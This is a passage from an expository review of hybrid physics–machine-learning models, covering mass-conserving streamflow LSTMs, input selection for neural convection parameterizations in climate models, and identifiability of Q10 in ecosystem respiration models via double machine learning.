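The conserving model has to get something wrong. It could match both the flow and the evaporation by draining 100 mm from storage, but not every year. The unconstrained network learns to predict more flow than this gauge's readings imply, and its output doesn't show the correction.

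The conserving model's error is easier for an overseer to find, but only if someone has another estimate of evaporation. Without one, 400 mm looks reasonable. The balance also doesn't protect the forecast from a change in the gauge. Both models that match the river have learned to turn 500/900 of the recorded rain into flow. If someone repairs the gauge and the models keep using that share, both will predict about 556 mm the next year, although the river still carries 500 mm.

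Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, investigated how much such errors matter. The hydrologist Keith Beven had suggested in 2020 that neural networks might beat conventional models because they are free to correct for faulty records. If so, a network that must conserve water should lose most of its advantage.

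Frame and colleagues compared the Sacramento model, a conventional bucket model, with an LSTM and a mass-conserving LSTM on 530 US basins. They trained each LSTM on all the basins together and calibrated the Sacramento model separately for each basin. They ran every model with two rainfall records, Daymet and NLDAS, which differ in long-term total rainfall, so at least one of them must be biased. They trained and calibrated the models on data from 1999 to 2008 and tested them on the preceding decade.

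| Measure and rainfall record | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median NSE, Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Median NSE, NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information, Daymet | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Mutual information, NLDAS | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Frame and colleagues concluded that enforcing the water balance reduces accuracy, because networks can learn to correct biased rainfall data, but this explains only a small part of the gap between neural and conventional models. The NSE scores strongly support the second conclusion. Enforcing the balance accounts for 0.01 of the 0.12 gap with Daymet data and none of the 0.07 gap with NLDAS data.

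The result is less clear when measured by the mutual information between predicted and observed flow, calculated over all the basins together. On that measure, the mass-conserving LSTM falls short of the LSTM by roughly two fifths of the gap, a fraction based on rounded figures. Frame and colleagues treat the difference between the two networks as an upper limit on the harm from enforcing the water balance, since the mass-conserving design may have other weaknesses, such as how it handles unobserved losses.

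The loss of accuracy also depends on the rainfall record. Frame and colleagues scored each basin with the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines correlation, average error and variability and, like NSE, is 1 for a perfect model. With Daymet rainfall, the LSTM scored higher in 323 basins and the mass-conserving version in 208. With NLDAS rainfall, the mass-conserving version scored higher in 282 basins and the LSTM in 249.

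This fits the biased-rainfall explanation, because Daymet appears to be the more biased record. It probably overstates rain in the eastern United States, where the Sacramento model predicted far too much flow when it used Daymet. The mass-conserving LSTM didn't have this problem, and its long-term flow totals were slightly better than the LSTM's. It can send surplus rain to its sink, whereas the Sacramento model's equations leave it less freedom to do so.

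Missing rain, as in the gauge example, should be harder for the mass-conserving LSTM to handle, because it can remove extra water but can't add water beyond its precipitation input. *A Mass Conservation Relaxed (MCR) LSTM Model for Streamflow Simulation Across CONUS* (2025) describes a version that can do both. Across 531 US basins, it was more accurate than the strict version but less accurate than an ordinary LSTM. In the western states, its advantage seemed to come from water that enters basins by routes other than precipitation. The correction is at least visible, because the model computes how much water it adds. But the streamflow record isn't enough to determine whether the added water represents an underground inflow or a gauge error.

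Accuracy aside, Frame and colleagues consider enforcing the balance necessary when a river model is part of a model of the whole Earth. A small unexplained loss in each basin might not matter to a flood forecaster, but over a long simulation such losses could drain the Earth model's water cycle.

### Short records and extreme floods

Frame and colleagues trained their networks on nine years of data from hundreds of basins, which may be enough for the networks to learn the water balance without having it built in. Building it in should help more when data are scarce. The main evidence for this comes from a withdrawn preprint, Li and Zhao's *Robustness of the long short-term memory network in rainfall-runoff prediction* (2024). They trained separate models for each of 531 US basins, using between 1 and 15 years of data and ten random starting points for each network.

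| Years of training data | Median KGE, LSTM | Median KGE, mass-conserving LSTM | Basins where the balance significantly raised accuracy | Basins where it reduced variation between random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.493 | 0.580 | 55% | 85% |
| 9 | 0.649 | 0.660 | 37% | 73% |

With 15 years of data, the last figure fell to 69%. The pattern makes sense because a network constrained to conserve water has less to learn from the records, and this advantage matters less as the records get longer.

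Li and Zhao describe the 37% as basins where the water balance made the network more robust to sparse data. In the public review of *Robustness of the long short-term memory network in rainfall-runoff prediction*, a referee objected that the figure measures accuracy, not robustness, and that a model can give consistent results from different random starts and still be wrong. The networks also differed in size as well as in the water balance. The LSTM had 50 hidden units and the mass-conserving version had 20, but the preprint reports a similar pattern with other settings in 50 of the basins.

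A more serious objection came up in the review of an earlier version, *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*. LSTMs work best when they learn from many basins at once, so the constraint may have looked helpful because it was compared with poor LSTMs, each trained on a single basin. This would also explain why Frame and colleagues found almost no benefit. The single-basin comparison is still relevant to a hydrologist with one short record. But that hydrologist could also start with a network trained on hundreds of other basins, and Li and Zhao didn't test whether the constraint would improve such a network.

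Extreme floods are another case where data are scarce, since the record may contain nothing comparable. The hybrids tested by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues slightly outperformed LSTMs on such floods, but conservation of water may not be the reason. An LSTM's final layer adds up a fixed number of values, each between −1 and 1, so a trained LSTM has a maximum flow it can predict. A bucket that drains in proportion to its contents has no such limit. The hybrids had both buckets and a water balance, so their advantage doesn't show which one helped.

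### Giving the stores their own targets

The balance limits the total water but doesn't determine what any one store represents. Engineers can address this by training a store to match a separate record of the quantity it is named after, much as a concept bottleneck model learns "bone spur" from radiologists' annotations. Hoedt and colleagues suggested using observations of soil moisture or groundwater to guide one of their memory cells.

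In *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a streamflow model with supervised snow and soil stores, without enforcing a water balance. They generated the data by running the Soil and Water Assessment Tool (SWAT), a widely used hydrological model, for 200 simulated years on a watershed in Minnesota. One LSTM learned to predict SWAT's snowpack from the weather, and another learned to predict its soil water. A third used both predictions and the weather to predict SWAT's streamflow. The table shows the results for the last 80 years, after training on the first 120.

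| Inputs to the streamflow network | Typical error (RMSE) | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Weather and predicted soil water | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Weather, predicted soil water and predicted snowpack | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Training on the last 120 years and testing on the first 80 gave nearly the same results. Khandelwal and colleagues call the score NSE, but their formula uses absolute errors instead of squared errors, so it isn't comparable with the NSE values above.

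Supervision also gave the intermediate quantities a more definite meaning. The LSTM that used only weather data learned hidden values that roughly followed soil water and snowpack, but its "snow" value declined much more gradually than SWAT's snow. With a supervised store, researchers don't have to search the hidden values for one that resembles snow, and they can measure how far the prediction is from its target.

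The improvement in streamflow predictions may not come entirely from the physics. Each LSTM received 180 days of weather at a time, but soil water can build up over years. The soil-water network started each new period from its own last estimate, which could carry information about older weather that the weather-only network never received. A fairer comparison would give both designs information from equally far back.

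Khandelwal and colleagues trained the three networks separately, so streamflow errors could not train the snow and soil predictions to carry hidden information. They planned to train the networks together later so that streamflow errors could improve those predictions. In image classifiers, joint training encouraged concept scores to carry extra information about the target. The streamflow network also receives the weather directly, which gives it a side channel around the snow and soil predictions. A hydrologist's correction to the soil water might therefore change the forecast less than the design suggests, but Khandelwal and colleagues did not test this.

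The simulated targets limit the conclusions further. SWAT computes streamflow partly from its own soil water and snowpack, so these variables are bound to be useful for predicting SWAT's streamflow. In a real basin, SWAT's soil water could be wrong. A network trained to reproduce it would reproduce the error, and its predictions would match their targets closely but mislead anyone who took them for actual soil moisture. Khandelwal and colleagues present the work as a test of how well a network can imitate SWAT, and they leave real rivers for future work.

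Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling...*, come closer to real measurements. They built small mass-conserving models for 513 US basins and trained the snow store against a daily University of Arizona snow map based on ground observations. The map covers the country in 4-kilometre squares, so many of its values are estimates for places between measuring sites. They report that models of this kind can be about as accurate as LSTMs. They had no such target for soil, and they label that store X instead of "soil moisture" to make clear that it is a conceptual quantity that nobody observed. The neutral label makes readers less likely to mistake an untrained variable for a measured one.

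A measured store is especially useful when combined with the water balance. Suppose a gauge has recorded 300 mm of precipitation since the start of winter, and the river has carried away 40 mm. The water balance implies that the other 260 mm went into the snowpack, the soil and the air, but not how much went to each. If a survey finds that the snowpack holds 180 mm of water, 80 mm is left to divide between the soil and the air.

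If the survey instead finds 320 mm, the records contradict each other, because the snowpack can't contain more water than has fallen. Gauges often catch too little snow in wind, so this could easily happen. A model that conserves water cannot match both records, and the mismatch in its snow store would alert a hydrologist to the problem. An unconstrained network could predict 320 mm of water in the snowpack from 300 mm of precipitation without any visible error.

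## Expert-chosen inputs in climate models: one set that encoded the outcome and one that survived warming

The river models took in ordinary weather data, and hydrologists put their expertise into the stores, equations and training targets. Climate modellers often put theirs into the choice of inputs. An input with a fixed physical definition can still be a bad choice if it encodes the outcome, or if warming will push its values outside the range of the training data.

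### Storms too small for the grid

A typical climate model divides the atmosphere into columns 50 to 100 km wide, and each column into layers that each have a single temperature, humidity and wind. A thunderstorm may be only a few kilometres across, so the model cannot simulate it directly. Yet convection, the rising of warm, moist air that builds such storms, carries much heat and moisture upwards. Models with a grid of a few kilometres can simulate convection, but they need so much computation that researchers can run them globally for months, not for the centuries that climate research needs.

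Coarse models therefore use a parameterization, a stand-in that estimates the combined effect of a column's storms from its average conditions. Physicists have traditionally written these by hand, and they are a major source of uncertainty in climate projections. A neural network can instead learn one from a short fine-grid simulation. Researchers average the fine grid into coarse cells and work out how much of the heating and moistening in each cell the large-scale winds leave unexplained:

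change in heat = effect of large-scale winds + Q₁,

change in water = effect of large-scale winds + Q₂.

The network has to predict Q₁ and Q₂ for every layer from the state of the column. Some networks instead predict upward flows of heat and water, and the climate model can compute the same changes from those flows.

In an offline test, researchers give the network stored columns from the fine-grid simulation and score each prediction separately. In an online test, they run the network inside the climate model, where each prediction changes the air and therefore the network's next input. A 180-day run with 30-minute steps needs 8,640 predictions for every column. The stored columns are always realistic, but online the network's own errors can produce columns unlike any it was trained on.

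### Rain as a sign of the storm that made it

In *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON*, Heuer, Schwabe and colleagues (2023) trained networks for ICON, a German weather and climate model. They used two months of simulated weather over the tropical Atlantic, averaged from a 2.5 km grid into cells about 80 km wide. They based the inputs on the convection scheme of ECHAM6, an established climate model. The inputs included three components of the wind, a measure of the air's energy, and five forms of water: vapour, cloud droplets, cloud ice, rain and snow. The researchers left out location and sunlight so that the networks would have to learn from the state of the air.

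A U-Net, which processes the column at several vertical scales, performed best of the four kinds of neural network and several simpler methods tested. It explained about 90% of the variation in the outputs on held-out data (R² = 0.90).

To find out which inputs the U-Net relied on, Heuer and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Suppose a network's average prediction for the strength of convection is 10, and its prediction for one column is 20. Knowing only the column's rain would move the prediction to 16, and knowing only its humidity would move it to 12. If rain is counted first, it adds 6 and humidity then adds 4. If humidity is counted first, it adds 2 and rain then adds 8. The Shapley value of an input is its average contribution over all the orders, which is 7 for rain and 3 for humidity. The Shapley values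 for a prediction always add up to the difference between that prediction and the average.

The U-Net had 207 inputs (nine quantities at 23 heights), too many to try in every order, so software approximated the values. Rain accounted for more than half of the total importance, and snow came second.

Shapley values show how much a network uses an input, but an expert has to judge whether the network should use it. In the stored data, rain is an excellent sign of convection because convection has usually just produced it. Inside a climate model, the network has to predict the convection before any convective rain falls. If it predicts convection only where rain is already falling, there may never be much rain to detect. Rain is a proxy for the outcome here, like the blood-pressure drugs in Kapoor and Narayanan's example.

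Heuer and colleagues then retrained the U-Net without rain and snow. Its R² fell by only about 0.03, and no single input dominated any more. They ran both versions inside ICON, starting ten simulations of each from different days.

| Network | Used in the tropics only | Used worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| With rain and snow | all ten runs lasted the full 180 days | runs failed after about 6 to 18 hours |
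| Without rain and snow | all ten runs lasted the full 180 days | runs lasted about 115 days on average, and two lasted 180 |

The original network also ran stably for 180 days in the tropics, so stability there is not evidence that removing the inputs helped. The rainfall is better evidence. In the first two weeks of a tropical run, the rate that only one value in 10,000 exceeded was 13.1 mm an hour for the reduced network. It was 1.3 mm for the original, which relied on rain and produced hardly any heavy rain. ICON's conventional scheme produced 6.7 mm, and the fine-grid simulation 18.4 mm. The fine-grid figure is only a rough target, because that simulation covered one ocean region in different years, but the two networks ran under the same conditions.

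The worldwide runs are harder to interpret because both networks were trained only on tropical weather and had to extrapolate. Outside the tropics, much of the rain comes from large weather fronts, so a network that uses rain as a sign of convection may predict convection that isn't there. This would still be a fault of the input, but a different one from confusing cause and effect.

Removing rain and snow still left serious problems. After a month, the reduced network had smoothed away most of the structure in tropical water vapour, leaving a nearly uniform moist band. When used worldwide, it produced negative amounts of water vapour near the poles. Heuer and colleagues suggest that the smoothing may occur because training on squared error favours predictions of average conditions. They also mention that the reduced network is less accurate near the ground and may fail over steep terrain.

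The researchers skipped one obvious check, an offline test on stored data from elsewhere, because they expected it to miss the fault. In any stored simulation, the convection has already happened, so the rain is in the data for the network to use.

### Moisture at the top of the storm

Climate modellers had encountered a similar problem four years earlier. In *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019) trained a network on a simulated ocean-covered planet, averaging its 4 km grid into cells 160 km wide. The network's inputs included temperature and humidity at every height, an ordinary way to describe a column of air. When they ran the network inside a coarse model, the simulation crashed within days.

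To find the cause, they calculated how each output responded to a small change in each input. Adding one gram of water per kilogram of air near the top of the weather layer, about 12 km up, made the network dry every layer below by more than 10 grams per kilogram a day. This makes no physical sense, because storms start in the lower air and grow upwards, so conditions near the ground should matter most.

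The network had learned a correlation that exists because storms lift moisture to these heights. The moisture lasts only about three hours there, so moist air nearly always means that a storm is raining below. When the network ran inside the climate model, relying on this correlation produced a feedback loop. A little extra moisture high up made the network predict more rain and heating, the heated air rose faster, and the rising air carried up more moisture, until single grid cells turned into enormous storms. Heuer and colleagues' network also treated an effect of convection as a cause, but it produced too little heavy rain in the tropics.

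Brenowitz and Bretherton removed humidity above roughly the 450-millibar level (about 6 km up) and temperature above roughly the 225-millibar level (about 11 km up) from the network's inputs, which they called "a rather crude human intervention". The new network ran for up to 100 days without crashing, and its short-term forecasts were better than those of a coarse model without any parameterization. But the average climate drifted. Over days 5 to 10, the main tropical circulation was half as strong as it should have been.

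Later work showed how hard it is to know which inputs to remove. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, combined the network's responses with simplified equations for atmospheric waves. With all the inputs, some growing waves travelled at up to 50 metres a second. Removing only the temperatures left that speed unchanged, and removing only the humidities raised it to 100. Removing both slowed the growing waves to about 1 metre a second.

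Networks trained with data from another climate model still crashed after the same remedy. *Use of neural networks for stable, accurate and physically consistent parameterization* (2020) describes a network that became stable without the removal of any inputs from below the stratosphere, the calm layer above the weather. Physical reasoning can identify a suspicious input, but modellers have to run the network online to find out whether removing it is necessary or enough.

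Experts also should not remove everything that convection has caused. In *Sampling Hybrid Climate Simulation at Scale to Reliably Improve Machine Learning Parameterization*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 330 networks for each of nine designs and ran all 2,970 inside a climate model. Networks that received the heating and moistening from the previous time step were more accurate and more stable than those that did not. In *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes with Real Geography and Full-physics Emulation*, Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2024) also used such inputs, and their model ran stably for five years with real continents and seasons. They had made several other improvements, so Lin and colleagues' comparison is better evidence about the inputs.

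Past heating and moistening are results of convection, just as rain is. But an organised storm tends to continue, and recent convection provides some information about a column's internal structure that its average temperature and humidity do not fully describe. The danger in Heuer and colleagues' case was that the network depended so heavily on existing rain that it could not start convection properly without it.

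### Letting an algorithm choose the inputs

In *Causally-informed Deep Learning to Improve Climate Models and Projections* (2023), Iglesias-Suarez, Gentine and colleagues tried to replace such judgements with a statistical procedure that tests whether an input still helps to predict an output once other inputs are known. Suppose moist air near the ground causes both rain and moisture high up. High-level moisture and rain will then be correlated across all columns. But if the correlation disappears among columns with equally moist air near the ground, the procedure drops high-level moisture as a predictor of rain.

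Each of the 65 outputs had its own network, with 94 candidate inputs to select from. The selection procedure ran in each of the climate model's 8,192 columns and kept an input only if it passed in a large enough share of them. On average, each network kept 48 inputs. Most of the strongest links connected an output to conditions at the same height or in the lower atmosphere, as physicists would expect.

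Offline, these networks were about as accurate as networks with all 94 inputs. Online, both versions ran stably for a year, but the one with all the inputs made the tropics too cold and produced two tropical rain belts where the reference simulation had one. The version with selected inputs had a single belt and realistic temperatures.

This is encouraging, but the case for causal selection is weaker than it looks. An earlier network trained on the same kind of data had produced a realistic climate using all the inputs, and Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that training many networks could produce another good one. Their result also depended on how strict the selection was. A version that applied the same cut-off to every output had errors similar to those of the network with all the inputs, and some versions with stricter cut-offs crashed. Lin and colleagues found that establishing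 which design is better online may take around a hundred runs of each, so a comparison between single networks could easily reflect luck in training.

The procedure also assumes that the data include every common cause of the inputs and outputs. If one is missing, an input can pass the test without causing the output. *Towards Physically Consistent Deep Learning For Climate Model Parameterizations* (2024) extends this work by building the selection into the network, which avoids a search beforehand that could require a lot of computation.

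In a climate with sea surfaces 4 degrees warmer, the networks with selected inputs did as poorly in offline tests as those with all 94. When Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues applied the selection procedure to warmer and colder climates, it still picked nearly the same inputs. The causes of convection had hardly changed, but their values had moved outside the networks' training range.

### Humidity and temperature on a scale that moves with the climate

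Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, re-expressed the inputs using physical formulas chosen because their values cover nearly the same range in a cold climate and a warm one. A network trained in the cold climate would then not have to extrapolate in the warm one.

Humidity needed this most. Specific humidity is the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Its upper limit rises by about 6 or 7% per degree of warming, so air that is 8 degrees warmer can hold over 50% more vapour. Near sea level, air at 25 °C with 16 grams of vapour per kilogram is about 80% saturated. At 33 °C, the same saturation takes about 25 grams, which may be more than any value in the training data of a network trained on the colder climate.

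Beucler and colleagues therefore used relative humidity, the vapour as a share of this limit, which they calculate as

RH ≈ (R_v/R_d) × p q / e_sat(T),

where q is specific humidity, p is air pressure, e_sat(T) is the vapour pressure of saturated air at temperature T, and R_v and R_d are the gas constants of water vapour and dry air. In both examples it is about 80%. The formula keeps nearly all values between 0 and 1, and in the simulations their distribution changed little with warming. A scientific quantity is not enough by itself. Beucler and colleagues also tried the saturation deficit, the amount of vapour that air could still take up, but its range grows with warming much as specific humidity does.

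For temperature, they first tried subtracting each layer's temperature from the temperature near the surface. This failed high up, where temperatures hardly change as the surface warms. They had more success with buoyancy, the upward push on a parcel of air that is warmer than its surroundings. To calculate it, they imagine lifting a parcel from near the surface without letting it mix with other air. The parcel keeps its moist static energy,

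h = L_v q + c_p T + g z,

which combines the latent heat in its vapour, its ordinary heat and the energy of its height z. L_v is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, c_p is the heat capacity of air and g is gravity. The buoyancy at each height is then

B = g (h_parcel − h_sat) / (κ c_p T),

where h_sat is the energy that the surrounding air would have if it were saturated, and κ is a factor that allows for the heat of condensation. If the surface and the air above warm together, both energies rise and the difference between them changes much less. Buoyancy also bears directly on the question the network has to answer, because air that is lighter than its surroundings tends to rise.

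The third transformation divides latent heat flux, the energy that evaporation carries away from the surface, by the near-surface saturation deficit. The result depends mainly on wind speed and air density. The transformation works less well over land, where soil and plants also limit evaporation.

### Training in a cold climate and testing in a warm one

Beucler and colleagues simulated an ocean-covered planet at a reference surface temperature, at 4 degrees colder, and at 4 degrees warmer. They trained networks on the cold simulation and tested them on the warm one, a difference of 8 degrees.

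The researchers took care not to let the test climate influence the inputs. The transformations were fixed formulas with no trainable parameters. The researchers chose among candidates by comparing how well networks trained in the cold climate performed in the reference climate, then used the warm climate to confirm the choice. They knew beforehand that relative humidity stays fairly steady as the atmosphere warms. Using that knowledge was legitimate, because experts are asked to design inputs so that they can supply it.

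The table gives the average squared error over all outputs, in (W/m²)², for models trained on the cold ocean planet. The last column gives their error on a different climate model, which has continents and similarly cold temperatures.

| Model and inputs | Cold ocean planet (held-out data) | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
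| Neural network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Neural network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Neural network, transformed inputs and extra measures against overfitting | 198 | 483 | 224 |

In the cold climate, the choice of inputs made almost no difference. In the warm climate, the network with the original inputs had about five times the squared error of the network with transformed inputs, and did much worse than a simple linear regression. Training the network with the original inputs for longer in the cold climate made its errors in the warm climate larger. A network with the original inputs that was trained in the warm climate had an error of 362, and the network with transformed inputs came fairly close to that without any warm training data. Most of the improvement came from using relative humidity as an input, which alone cut the error in the warm tropics by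 a factor of 5 to 10.

The results for the planet with continents are less clear. The transformed inputs helped greatly, but linear regression was still better until Beucler and colleagues added standard measures against overfitting. In the other direction, from the planet with continents to the ocean planet, the transformation raised the network's error from 247 to 312. The formulas compensate for a change in temperature, but there is no reason to expect them to compensate for every other change.

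The transformed inputs also made the network's behaviour somewhat easier to check. With the original inputs, Shapley values linked heating at one height to temperature and humidity throughout the lower atmosphere, and some of these links resembled the false ones Brenowitz and Bretherton had found. With buoyancy and relative humidity, heating depended mainly on conditions near the same height. The formulas already account for the influence of surface air on the layers above, so the network has less to learn. A physicist therefore has more reason to suspect a strong link between distant heights in such a network.

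### Relative humidity inside a running model

Beucler and colleagues ran all their tests offline. Lin and colleagues provide the best online evidence, because one of their nine designs differed from the standard one only in using specific instead of relative humidity. Relative humidity made the simulations less likely to crash. Warming was not the reason, because every simulation was run in the climate that the network was meant to reproduce. Lin and colleagues had expected a benefit because a network's errors can push the simulated air outside the range of the training data, and relative humidity makes that less likely.

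Lin and colleagues also found that networks with lower offline errors generally had lower online errors. This is compatible with Heuer and colleagues' result, where the network that was more accurate offline did worse online, because a tendency across hundreds of networks allows for exceptions. In addition, none of Lin and colleagues' designs used rain as an input. Accuracy and stability did not always improve together. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the online error but made crashes more common. Lin and colleagues could measure online error only in runs that did not crash, so a design's error figure leaves out its worst failures.

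### Learning the inputs instead of designing them

Designing such inputs takes expertise and much trial and error. When Beucler and colleagues first tested the temperature transformation alone, it seemed to make networks worse, and they saw a benefit only when they combined it with relative humidity. In *CERA* (2025), Liu and O'Gorman used a network to find suitable inputs instead.

Their encoder turns the temperature and water content at each height into three numbers. Training has three aims, which the loss combines as

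L = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) L_reconstruction + λ₁ L_prediction + λ₂ D.

The first term requires a decoder to recover the original temperature and water content from the three numbers. The second is the error in predicting the effects of convection. The third term, D, measures how far the distributions of two of the numbers differ between the present climate and one 4 degrees warmer, by sorting the values from each climate and averaging the gaps between values of equal rank. The predictor receives only these two numbers, so the third number can hold any information the decoder needs that does not match across climates.

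Liu and O'Gorman compared this method with Beucler and colleagues' relative humidity and buoyancy, using five random starts for each.

| Inputs | Average R², present climate | Average R², 4 degrees warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Original temperature and water content | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned by the encoder | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The learned inputs were also better at reproducing the most extreme rainfall in the warm climate, while the hand-designed ones led to too little rain at almost every intensity. But the hand-designed inputs gave more consistent results across random starts. When Liu and O'Gorman included radiation to match the earlier study more closely, the two methods did about equally well in the warm climate.

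The comparison isn't entirely even, because the encoder trained on temperatures and humidities from the warm climate, though not on the corresponding convection. In practice, those temperatures and humidities would have to come from an existing climate model or from adjusted present-day observations. Any error in this forecast of the future atmosphere could affect the learned inputs, whereas relative humidity doesn't require such a forecast.

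The learned numbers also have no names. A meteorologist can see that a relative humidity of 300% is wrong, but wouldn't know what value to expect for the encoder's first number. Liu and O'Gorman suggest searching for simple formulas that reproduce the learned numbers, which might make them readable. Until someone finds such formulas, using the learned numbers improves accuracy but makes it harder for experts to spot implausible values, and being able to spot them is one of the main reasons for using expert-defined inputs.

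### Two ways to leave the training data

A panel of atmospheric scientists could reasonably have approved every input list in these studies. Rain content came from an established physical scheme, and specific humidity is a standard variable in climate models. Testing accuracy on familiar data would not have shown the panel which lists were flawed. Models were slightly more accurate with rain and snow as inputs, and almost equally accurate with specific or relative humidity.

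Specific humidity failed as an input when the climate warmed, which an offline test could show because the new values were outside the training range. The rain input instead caused errors when the network had to generate the weather itself, and Heuer and colleagues expected offline data from other places not to reveal this. Passing one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a network will pass the other. For example, causal selection improved an online simulation of the present climate but gave no advantage in the warmer one.

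Heuer and colleagues saw a warning sign in the Shapley values before they ran anything online, and such a check takes much less computing than a set of half-year simulations. The check worked because they knew that rain is mostly a result of convection. It would have been less useful for specific humidity, which does influence convection and which a sound network should use.

Climate projections need a network that works online, inside a running climate model, as the climate warms. Beucler and colleagues tested their inputs in a warmer climate, but only offline. Lin and colleagues' online tests of relative humidity used an unchanged climate. Liu and O'Gorman leave online tests of their learned inputs to future work.

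## Respiration and evaporation models that fit the data with the wrong parts

A formula defines relative humidity, so it means the same thing in every climate model. Hybrid models of plants and soils also contain named quantities that training has to estimate, such as how strongly warmth speeds up respiration. In the river models, daily parameters lost their meaning partly because they compensated for badly arranged stores. But a named quantity can be wrong even when the equation containing it is exactly right and the model fits its data almost perfectly.

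### Two explanations for the same respiration

Plants, animals and microbes release carbon dioxide, and the total for a piece of land is its ecosystem respiration. Ecologists often describe it with the formula

R_eco = R_b × Q10^((T − T_ref)/10),

where T is the air temperature and T_ref is a reference temperature, here 15 °C. R_b is the base respiration, the rate at the reference temperature, which varies with the season and with moisture. Q10 is the factor by which respiration grows when the air warms by 10 degrees. In a hybrid model, a neural network computes R_b from the weather and the season, while training fits Q10 as a single constant. Ecologists want to know Q10 for its own sake, because it affects how much carbon the land will release in a warmer climate.

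Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Hybrid Modeling with Double Machine Learning*, explain why the data may not determine it. If the network that computes R_b receives temperature as an input, it can multiply the base respiration by a power of any positive number c, while training divides Q10 by c:

R_eco = [R_b × c^((T − T_ref)/10)] × (Q10/c)^((T − T_ref)/10).

The powers of c cancel at every temperature, so the prediction doesn't change. Suppose the true base respiration is 4 and the true Q10 is 1.5, but a model's fitted Q10 is 3, so c is 0.5.

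| Temperature | True base respiration | Respiration with Q10 = 1.5 | Model's base respiration | Respiration with Q10 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 4 | 4 / 1.5 = 2.67 | 8 | 8 / 3 = 2.67 |
| 15 °C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 °C | 4 | 4 × 1.5 = 6 | 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

More respiration measurements at these temperatures could not reveal the error. The base respiration has leaked because it now includes a temperature effect that Q10 should represent.

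An ecologist who knows the right Q10 can't fix the model just by changing that value. Changing it from 3 to 1.5 without retraining lowers the prediction at 25 °C from 6 to 3. The error may also appear in hotter weather. At 35 °C the true respiration is 9, and the model matches this only if its network lowers the base respiration from 2 to 1. If the training data included no temperatures that high and the network leaves the base respiration at 2, the model predicts 18.

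Other formulas that multiply two unknown quantities have the same weakness. *A mathematical theory and governed graph architecture* (2026) describes two emission models linked to photosynthesis. Scaling up one set of parameters while scaling down an unobserved supply of electrons or carbon reproduced all 12 test conditions exactly.

### Estimating Q10 with double machine learning

To test whether a hybrid model could recover Q10, Cohrs and colleagues generated artificial respiration data with a Q10 of 1.5, using temperatures measured at a tower in Neustift, Austria. They then trained the network and Q10 together, using 100 samples of each size. When the network received temperature as an input, the average estimate of Q10 was between 2.1 and 2.3, and larger samples hardly narrowed the spread of estimates. They attribute these values to the starting value of Q10, the network's built-in tendencies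 and the first steps of training, and warn that people could mistake the result for a real estimate.

When the network's inputs excluded temperature, the estimates approached 1.5 as the sample size grew. But they were still unreliable with little data, especially when the researchers used dropout to prevent overfitting.

Double machine learning, a method from econometrics, estimates how one quantity affects another when something else influences both. Here the season influences both temperature and respiration, so a simple comparison of summer with winter would mix the two effects. Taking logarithms turns the respiration formula into a sum:

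log R_eco = log R_b + ((T − T_ref)/10) × log Q10.

The method then has four steps:

1. Train one model to predict log respiration from the season and any other chosen inputs, but not from temperature.
2. Train a second model to predict temperature from the same inputs.
3. On data that neither model saw in training, subtract the predictions from the measured values. This leaves the part of respiration and the part of temperature that the inputs do not explain.
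4. Fit a straight line that predicts the unexplained respiration from the unexplained temperature. With temperature in units of 10 degrees, the slope is log Q10.

For example, suppose a night is 5 degrees warmer than expected for the season, and respiration is 22% higher than expected. Five degrees is half of ten, so the estimate of Q10 from this night is 1.22², or about 1.5. Once the researchers have Q10, they hold it fixed and train another network to predict the base respiration. This network can safely use temperature as an input because it can't change Q10.

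On the artificial data, double machine learning approached the true Q10 faster than joint training did, and dropout harmed it little. The pattern was similar when the true Q10 was 1.25 or 1.75. Cohrs and colleagues then used 4,331 real measurements from Neustift. They used only nighttime data because a tower measures net carbon dioxide exchange, and photosynthesis hides respiration during the day.

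| Method | Average Q10 over 100 random starts |
|---|---|
| Joint training, with temperature in the base respiration | 2.8 |
| Joint training, without temperature in the base respiration | 1.3 |
| Double machine learning | 1.4 |

Nobody knows the true Q10 at Neustift. Cohrs and colleagues cite an earlier study that found values of about 1.4 after removing the effect of the season. This supports their estimate, but the support depends on how both studies treat the season. The joint training runs that included temperature instead gave values between 2.5 and 3.5. Agreement among random starts is therefore weak evidence that the data determine a value.

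The formula is still ambiguous under double machine learning, which gets a single answer by assuming that temperature has no direct effect on base respiration, so that Q10 accounts for the whole direct effect. The data can't confirm this assumption, and Cohrs and colleagues say users must state which quantities they think cause which. With the real data, for instance, they treat the dryness of the air as part of base respiration, so their Q10 leaves out any effect that warmth has by drying the air. An unmeasured influence on both temperature and respiration would also bias the result.

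### Preferring the simplest explanation

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)*, let the base respiration depend on temperature but replace the usual network with smooth curves that people can plot. Training penalises extra inputs and sharp bends in the curves. Hiding an error in Q10 requires an extra curve for temperature, which this penalty discourages.

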